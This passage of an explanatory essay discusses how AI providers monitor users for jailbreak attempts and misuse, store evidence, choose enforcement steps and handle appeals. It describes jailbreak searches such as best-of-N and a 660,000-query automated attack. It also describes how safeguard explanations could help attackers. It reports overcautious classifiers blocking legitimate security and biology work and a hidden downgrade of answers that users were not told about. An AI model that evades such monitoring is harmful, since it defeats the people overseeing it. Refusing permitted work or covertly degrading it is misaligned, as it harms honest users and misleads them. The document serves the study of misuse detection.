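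Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A provider that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person request human review, give their side and contest the decision. Where it applies, the EU's Digital Services Act also requires providers to explain bans.

The rules on data minimisation and storage limitation favour deleting a user's messages, but a user who wants to contest a ban may need those messages to show that the provider was wrong.

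### Text, embeddings, fingerprints or a score

Detecting best-of-N, Anthropic's best-known example, is one of the weaker reasons for storing full text. A detector can often recognise the attack's near-duplicate prompts from fingerprints like Blacklight's. Fingerprints can't show whether the prompts asked for something dangerous, but the provider could store with each one whether the model refused. Detecting espionage and projects split across several requests is a better reason, because it requires understanding what the messages mean together.

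A provider also needs the original text to repair its safeguards. When a new jailbreak works, the provider's developers have to read the prompt to find out why, and then train the classifier on it. A summary would not fully replace the original. Anthropic gave this need for repair as a reason for the 30-day rule.

Gogia observes that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information. This applies to all of these methods, so the practical question is how little a system can store and still detect that behaviour.

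| Stored form | What it can catch | What a leak reveals | Can a flagged user contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | All the patterns, including split-up projects | Everything the user wrote | Yes, if a reviewer reads it |
| Embeddings | Near-duplicates and many rewordings | Subjects, and confirmation of guesses | Partly |
| Fingerprints | Copies and slight edits | Which users sent matching text | Partly |
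| Running risk score | A build-up of refusals or other signals | Whom the provider suspects | Hardly |

An embedding can reveal private information about a user, even though it looks like a meaningless list of numbers. A thief with the embeddings and the model that produced them could compute the embedding of "I think I am pregnant" and look for users with a close match, without reconstructing anyone's exact words.

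Fingerprints are safer because they depend on a secret value. A thief who doesn't have the secret can see that two users sent overlapping text but can't check what the text was. The provider should store the secret separately, because a thief who has it can compute the fingerprints of a million likely prompts and look for matches. The tradeoff is that fingerprints miss paraphrases.

Fingerprints and embeddings both allow a limited kind of appeal. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, so a user who has kept a copy of a message can submit it, and the provider can check whether it matches its record. This also works for embeddings if the provider keeps the model that produced them. A user who hasn't kept a copy has no way to find out what the provider is objecting to.

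A running score takes up only a few bytes and doesn't reveal what a person asked. But a leaked score still casts suspicion on the user, and nobody can check whether it is justified. In the earlier invented example of Wald's test, three straight refusals added up to 10.2, which was enough to flag the user. If the provider later discovers that a filter had been refusing every question about one enzyme, it can't tell from the scores alone which users reached 10.2 because of that filter, so it has to clear all of them or none.

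The provider could fix this by keeping a somewhat larger record. For each query, it could store the time, the model version, the filter that acted and whether the query was refused, but not the text. It could then subtract 3.40 for every refusal that came from the faulty filter. The provider still couldn't tell from this record whether a user had given three conflicting explanations for wanting the same information, or whether a refused question was harmless.

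Storing text only after a flag, as PSP mostly does, can distort the record, though it seems like a sensible compromise between these extremes. Suppose a biologist sends 100 questions about an enzyme and a classifier flags 30. A reviewer who sees only those 30 sees nothing but suspicious messages and misses the 70 that would have shown an ordinary research project. PSP's random sampling helps a little, since at a hypothetical rate of 5% it would preserve three or four of the 70. A provider could instead hold all text for a short time and, when it flags a user, preserve the surrounding messages too. Honest users would lose some privacy but have a better chance of clearing themselves.

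### Judging the responses instead of the user

A provider could also limit what it remembers by not trying to draw conclusions about users. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach to psychological harm, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. An affectionate reply may be harmless to one person but part of a damaging pattern for another, depending on circumstances that the logs don't contain. A monitor therefore can't reliably identify which users have been harmed.

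The Microsoft researchers propose measuring the model's behaviour. They define eight things a model might do, including claiming to have emotions, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships and promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence. A detector checks each response for these behaviours, and the provider studies how often they occur and whether they cluster. The provider doesn't have to decide anything about the user, and the researchers had less need to label sensitive messages from users.

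The paper's best detector works in two stages. A classifier that uses little compute picks out responses that might show one of the eight behaviours, and a language model then checks only those. On average across the behaviours, 86% of its detections were correct and it found 76% of the cases. On WildChat, the first stage reduced the number of language model checks by 97.1%. The accuracy figures depend on a single human annotator's labels, and most of the material was artificial.

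Akpinar and colleagues distinguish their problem from jailbreaking, which has an adversary, a definite standard of success and an identifiable point of failure, but their argument still applies in part. No one can tell from a log whether the person who kept asking about the bank's login page had a contract to test it, just as no one can tell whether an affectionate reply hurt someone. Isak and Dressman, two of Akpinar's co-authors, had already taken a similar approach to misuse with Magnet, which examines only the model's output.

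However, judging responses works poorly against an attacker who is still searching for a prompt that works. If a best-of-N attacker gets 999 refusals and then a harmful answer, a monitor that checked only the responses for harm would flag nothing until the thousandth, when the attacker already had the answer.

Even for psychological harm, some information about the user seems too valuable to give up, such as the warning signs in OpenAI's safety summaries. If someone mentions on Monday that they want to die and asks on Thursday how many painkillers are in a packet, a record of how affectionate the model's replies were would not help the model answer.

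## What happens to people who are flagged, including the innocent?

Someone who has mentioned wanting to die needs more careful answers, which a provider can give if it remembers what they said. After a cybersecurity or biology flag, the provider has more options, ranging from checking the next request more strictly to closing the account and calling the police. If the flag is a mistake, a five-second delay hardly matters to a biologist, but losing their account in the middle of a project matters a great deal.

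The table lists the main responses from mildest to harshest. The last column contains suggestions for how strong the evidence should be before each one is used, and doesn't describe any company's rules.

| Response | Cost to an attacker | Cost to an honest user | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter checks | More failed attempts | A few more refusals | One plausible flag |
| Slower service | Time, mainly in long searches | Seconds per answer | One plausible flag |
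| Weaker model | The ability they came for | Worse answers, sometimes useless ones | A flag on the request itself |
| Warning | Little | Worry, and avoidance of legitimate work | Several separate flags |
| Human review | Exposure of a false story | Privacy | Several flags, or one severe one |
| Suspension | An account, often easy to replace | Work, money and saved chats | Reviewed evidence of a prohibited goal |
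| Report to police | Possible arrest | An investigation and lasting suspicion | A specific, credible danger, or material the law requires providers to report |

A simple calculation shows why the evidence should get stronger down the table. Suppose that a response prevents an amount of harm $B$ if the user is an attacker and does an amount of harm $C$ if the user is honest. If $P$ is the probability that the user is an attacker, the response does more good than harm when $PB>(1-P)C$, which means

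$$P>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that switching a user to a weaker model prevents 90 units of harm if the user is an attacker and causes 1 unit if the user is honest, while a ban prevents 95 and causes 50. The weaker model is then worthwhile when the chance that the user is an attacker is above about 1%, and a ban when it is above about 34%. In the earlier base-rate example, one pattern of refusals meant a 5% chance that the user was an attacker, which would justify the weaker model but not the ban.

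A second signal raised that chance to 83%, but a ban is a better choice than the weaker model only when the chance is above 91%. Compared with the weaker model, a ban prevents only 5 more units of harm if the user is malicious, and it harms an honest user by 49 more units.

For a possible biological weapon, $B$ is so large that almost any suspicion passes the first test. That is a good reason to refuse a request, but it justifies a ban only if much of the danger would remain after a refusal. It might remain, because a refused attacker can keep searching for a jailbreak, while a ban interrupts the search until the attacker gets another account.

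### Delays and small charges

The mildest responses work best against attacks that take many queries. If an extra check takes five seconds, an honest user who has 20 requests checked loses less than two minutes. Someone who sends 660,000 queries one at a time, as many as UK AISI's automated attack needed, loses 38 days. An attacker with many accounts can send queries in parallel and lose much less time.

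OpenAI runs an additional check on some requests. The user can sometimes retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model that doesn't use this check. OpenAI says that Codex, its coding agent, won't switch models without telling the user.

Anthropic also charges customers for some requests to Opus 5 or 5.5 that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Anthropic says the charge is meant to "disrupt coordinated attacks". It applies to requests blocked by the biology, distillation and language-model development classifiers, which Anthropic says have its lowest false positive rates, but not to cybersecurity requests blocked at this stage.

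Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so a refused prompt of 1,000 tokens would cost 0.8 cents. A biologist mistakenly refused ten times would pay 8 cents, while an attacker refused 660,000 times would pay $5,280, or 16 times what AISI's whole search cost.

An account's history can also count in the user's favour. Anthropic says it is using "account trust signals" so that its classifiers block fewer legitimate requests, though it doesn't list the signals.

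### Fable 5 and the weaker model

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, flagged cybersecurity and biology requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Honest users usually still got an answer, and attackers got no more help than Opus 4.8 would give. By design, the classifiers blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin", and it was much larger than for any earlier model.

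Security specialists were among the first to notice the switch. Matt Suiche of the start-up Tolmo told TechCrunch that the request "write secure code" was enough to trigger it, according to The Context (2026). it-daily's *False Positives* describes developers' reports that words such as "vulnerable", "unsafe" and "hook" in a project's files also triggered it. "Unsafe" is a keyword in the programming language Rust, so it can appear in programs unrelated to security.

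For a third group of requests, from users who seemed to be developing an advanced language model, Fable 5's safeguards made its help less effective without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After two days of protest, Anthropic apologised and said it would visibly send these requests to Opus 4.8 too.

A hidden downgrade harms an honest user more than an open one. Developers who are told that a weaker model wrote an answer can check it more carefully or go elsewhere. Without that notice, they may rely on bad work and see no reason to complain. OpenAI had a similar problem with an earlier model. A post on its forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes the company's plan to notify users whose requests it was already rerouting. Codex displayed such a notice by April 2026, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026).

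After Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. In August, Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could then ask about lab results and symptoms with far fewer interruptions, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5.

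These fallbacks can also mislead anyone who later reads the user's history. On Opus 5 and 5.5, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text somebody else wrote can trigger one. If the user switches back to the stronger model, the original request, which is still in the conversation, may trigger the classifier again. One uploaded paper on toxins could therefore produce several flags on an honest student's account.

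Anthropic advises users that editing the message before retrying "often helps", and OpenAI suggests asking again with a narrower scope and without unnecessary exploit details. An honest user who follows this advice looks suspicious, because someone searching for a jailbreak would also leave a refusal followed by a series of rewordings. A provider that counts rewordings as evidence should give less weight to the kinds it recommends.

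### Warnings and temporary suspensions

A warning lets an honest user change or explain what they are doing before they lose anything. An attacker who receives one also learns that the provider has noticed the account. OpenAI describes its warnings as notices rather than suspensions, but continued violations may lead to restrictions or permanent deactivation. A user warned by mistake may not know what to change.

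OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary suspensions of API access when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If a business gives each of its end users an identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. A customer who thinks the suspension is a mistake and can't wait for the seven-day period to end can contact support.

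Suppose a company gives OpenAI no identifiers for its 2,000 end users and loses access for a week because of one of them. Even if OpenAI is right about that person, the other 1,999 lose the service too. A decision to ban an account should therefore consider everyone who depends on it, not just the suspect.

### Errors that affected security researchers and developers

In autumn 2026, a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything made it easy to use an AI agent to extract and read the software inside a device. People used it to remove advertising from smart TVs and revive gadgets that manufacturers had abandoned. Koebler (2026) reported in *Reverse Engineer Anything* that AI companies were cracking down on this work.

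A user known as log4j wrote on October 23 that OpenAI had banned their account for "cyber abuse", which cost them about $500. They said they had only studied Samsung TVs locally and never looked for vulnerabilities. Three days later, OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni called such blocks "mostly accidental" and said Codex users were free to reverse engineer, according to VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026).

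On November 3, log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored access, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The email didn't explain what had gone wrong. If the screenshot is genuine, OpenAI has confirmed that the ban was wrongful, but outsiders still can't tell whether one request or a pattern in the account's history caused it.

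log4j's complaint was public and attracted a lot of attention, which most banned users can't expect. In *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's forum, another user says that OpenAI admitted a mistaken ban and promised to restore the account but never did. Other unconfirmed complaints include a ban on a four-year-old account and a "Cyber Abuse" warning to a developer who had asked for a security review of their own code.

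Defenders have also complained about blocked requests. Vaughan lists reports from Codex users whose authorised security work or routine maintenance triggered the classifiers. One user said the classifiers made the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defending systems. These reports show what kinds of work can trigger a flag, but not how often it happens, because people whose requests go through don't file reports.

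After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, the company's staff first tried to analyse what the attackers had done with Claude Opus and Fable, according to 新智元. The safeguards treated the attack logs as an attack and refused many of the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines to reconstruct about 17,000 of the attackers' actions. The refusals delayed the victim at a bad moment and would have done nothing to stop the attackers.

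### Reports to the police

A report to the police can be very hard to undo. Even if officers quickly conclude that the user is innocent, they may already have searched a home or questioned an employer.

The most common reports concern child sexual abuse material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases. Of these, 12,614 came from comparing uploaded files with known abuse images. A match is much stronger evidence than a series of refused requests, because the provider doesn't have to guess what the user was trying to do.

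Threats of violence require more judgement. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it may contact the police if human reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In June 2025, it had banned the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had considered contacting the police but decided the activity didn't show a credible and imminent threat.

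A lower threshold might have brought in the police before the shooting. It would also have sent them to people writing crime fiction or venting anger, and probably to many more such people than future killers. The case shows that a ban alone can be a poor response to a danger outside the chat, because it stops the provider from seeing what the person says next without protecting a possible victim.

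Attempts to jailbreak a model are not, by themselves, a good reason to call the police, because the police need to know whom the user might hurt and how.

### What the ban and appeal figures mean

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the number of accounts the company banned between January and June 2026. The table compares these figures with those for the previous six months, which come from the report's January edition. The last three rows are calculated from the first three.

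| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Neither the 11% nor the 0.4% for 2026 is Anthropic's false positive rate. The 11% covers only people who appealed. They may be more likely to be innocent than other banned users, since someone running thousands of fraudulent accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. The 0.4% counts everyone who didn't appeal as rightly banned, but an innocent person may have opened an account with another company instead of appealing.

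If Anthropic's reviewers were always right and every innocent user appealed, there were 42,000 wrongful bans in the first half of 2026. If the users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, there were about 1.2 million. The true number is probably between these, but reviewers make mistakes, and some appeals may be about bans from the previous period.

The false positive rate is the share of honest users who get banned, so calculating it requires the number of honest users as well as the number of wrongful bans. If 50 million honest people (an invented number) had used Claude in those six months, the two estimates would give rates of 0.08% and 2.4%.

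The figures also provide very little information about jailbreak detection, because Anthropic bans people for violating its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its rules on which countries it serves. A person banned for using Claude in an unsupported country may never have had a request refused.

Between the two periods, bans rose about eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. The share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, so a greater willingness to appeal doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become better at finding them, or it may have banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove. Figures for each type of violation would help separate these explanations. A review of randomly chosen bans, including ones nobody appealed, would be even more useful.

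Comparable figures from OpenAI are hard to find. In its reports on malicious use, the company gives the number of networks it has disrupted, more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025, rather than the total number of accounts it has banned. According to VPNLab, it also hasn't said how many people lost their accounts over reverse engineering.

### Verified access

Providers can prevent some mistakes by finding out who a user is before any flag appears. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. OpenAI's equivalent for security work began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak. Approved users get less restrictive safeguards.

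Verification works because attackers are rarer among verified users. If one in 10,000 ordinary users is an attacker but only one in a million verified users is, then after the same run of refusals, the odds that a verified user is an attacker are a hundred times lower. Verification also makes a ban harder for an attacker to get around, because they can't easily get a second verified identity.

Verification makes an account worth stealing, so OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key as well as a paid plan and a successful identity check. Daybreak covers work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, which seems to include log4j's television.

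These programmes still leave out many honest people. Anthropic's biology programme is for organisations, so an independent researcher may not qualify. Daybreak isn't available in every region. If OpenAI rejects an applicant, its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher says that OpenAI turned them down even though they had passed its identity check, while Anthropic approved them at once.

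Approved users can also lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI removed some individual users from Daybreak Blue, the programme's lower tier, while correcting a technical problem in its verification process. "This was our error", OpenAI says on its help page. Those users had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

Approval doesn't remove every safeguard. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but reducing them on Astra requires the higher tier, Daybreak Red. Opus 5.5 isn't available in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. A verified user can therefore still build up a record of refusals, and the provider should compare it with the records of other verified users.

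### Protection for people who test the safeguards

Researchers have to try to break a model's safeguards to find out whether they work. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other researchers proposed that AI companies offer a "safe harbour" to people who do this in good faith. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

The proposal has two parts. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules for reporting what they find. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. To keep attackers from abusing this protection, a company could let universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or it could commit to a transparent appeals process.

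Vouching in advance is better evidence than an explanation after a flag, because an attacker has good reason not to register their name and plans before sending the first prompt. But companies might approve mainly well-known institutions and leave out the graduate student whose traffic looks just like an attacker's.

By 2026, researchers still had only piecemeal protection. In January, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise of legal protection for good-faith AI research, but it protects researchers only where a company adopts it. In June, Anthropic announced a HackerOne programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. In the announcement, Anthropic promised to review submissions, but it didn't promise to leave alone the accounts that researchers used to find the jailbreaks. In the UK, the AI Security Institute's *From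 bugs to bypasses*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre, examines how far the established practice of reporting software flaws could work for AI safeguards.

A company could reasonably argue against exempting a researcher's account from all enforcement, because anyone who stole or borrowed the account could then search for jailbreaks freely. It could instead exempt the researcher from automatic bans but keep recording flags, and ask about any work outside the agreed subject. That would also protect the researcher from losing months of work to an automated mistake.

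### How much should a provider explain?

A user who is told only that they broke "the usage policies" can hardly argue that they didn't. OpenAI asks people who appeal a deactivation to include relevant context about how they used the account, which is difficult without knowing which conversation caused the problem, and harder still if they can no longer read their conversations. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* describes unverified complaints from November 2026 that closures had cut people off from their saved chats.

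The argument against giving explanations is that attackers read them too. Anthropic gave this reason for hiding the limits on Fable 5's help with language-model development. Willison quotes its statement that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and making them robust takes time. Anthropic said hidden safeguards could be narrower and produce very few false positives. It still concluded that hiding the limits was the wrong choice.

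The more specific an explanation is, the more it helps an attacker. Naming one of four categories, such as biology or cybersecurity, gives at most two bits of information, and usually much less, because the attacker already knows the subject of the request. Pointing to the one word in a 500-word prompt that triggered the classifier could give about nine bits. An attacker who received that after every refusal could improve their prompts much faster.

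How often the provider explains itself also matters. AISI's attack needed about 660,000 answers from the classifier, more than the number of appeals Anthropic received from all its users in half a year. An attacker can easily get an explanation for each refused query, but has to lose an account to get each explanation for a ban. A provider could therefore name only the category when it refuses a request and explain more fully when it bans someone, without very much helping attackers who need many answers.

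A fuller explanation might identify the conversations, the rule and the type of evidence, such as linked payment cards or repeated requests for the same prohibited information. Even this would sometimes be unwise. For example, telling a member of a fraud network which payment card exposed the network would help it hide its other accounts. A reviewer with access to the evidence could still check whether it supports the ban, even if the user can't see all of it.

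### The EU's rule on repeated misuse

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act is one of the few laws that say how to judge a user by a pattern of conduct. It requires online platforms to suspend people who frequently provide "manifestly illegal content", for a reasonable period and after a warning. The platform has to decide each case individually and consider at least four things:

- the number of illegal items within a given period
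- their proportion of everything the person provided in that period
- the gravity of the misuse and its consequences
- the person's intention, where the platform can identify it

The article applies the same test to people who frequently submit unfounded complaints. It also requires platforms to explain their policy in their terms, with examples of what they consider and how long suspensions last.

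The second factor, the proportion of requests refused, would prevent some of the errors that come from counting flags alone. The person who asked about one bank's login page had 40 of 41 queries refused, or 98%. A company's app had 40 of 80,000 refused, or 0.05%, so only the first record looks unusual. Proportion wouldn't help an honest biologist whose questions a model refuses 30% of the time, so the provider would have to consider what the biologist was asking for and why.

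Article 23 doesn't cover most conversations with chatbots, however. It applies to online platforms, which store information for users and spread it to the public. A private chat isn't spread to the public, and a request for a jailbreak usually isn't illegal content, even if it violates the provider's rules. Anthropic says only some features of Claude.ai fall under the Act. Article 23 also doesn't stop a platform from closing accounts under its own terms.

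Article 17 of the Act also requires hosting services, which include online platforms, to give reasons when they suspend or close an account because of illegal content or a breach of their terms. Article 18 requires them to tell the authorities if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Article 20 lets users of online platforms challenge suspensions through an internal complaints system, and platforms can't leave decisions on those complaints entirely to software.

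It is unsettled whether a chatbot that stores private conversations counts as a hosting service. If it doesn't, a user banned for publishing something through a chatbot's public sharing feature could have a right under the Act to get an explanation and file a complaint, but a user banned for typing the same thing in a private chat would not. The private-chat user might still have rights under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, but only if losing the account affected them seriously enough.
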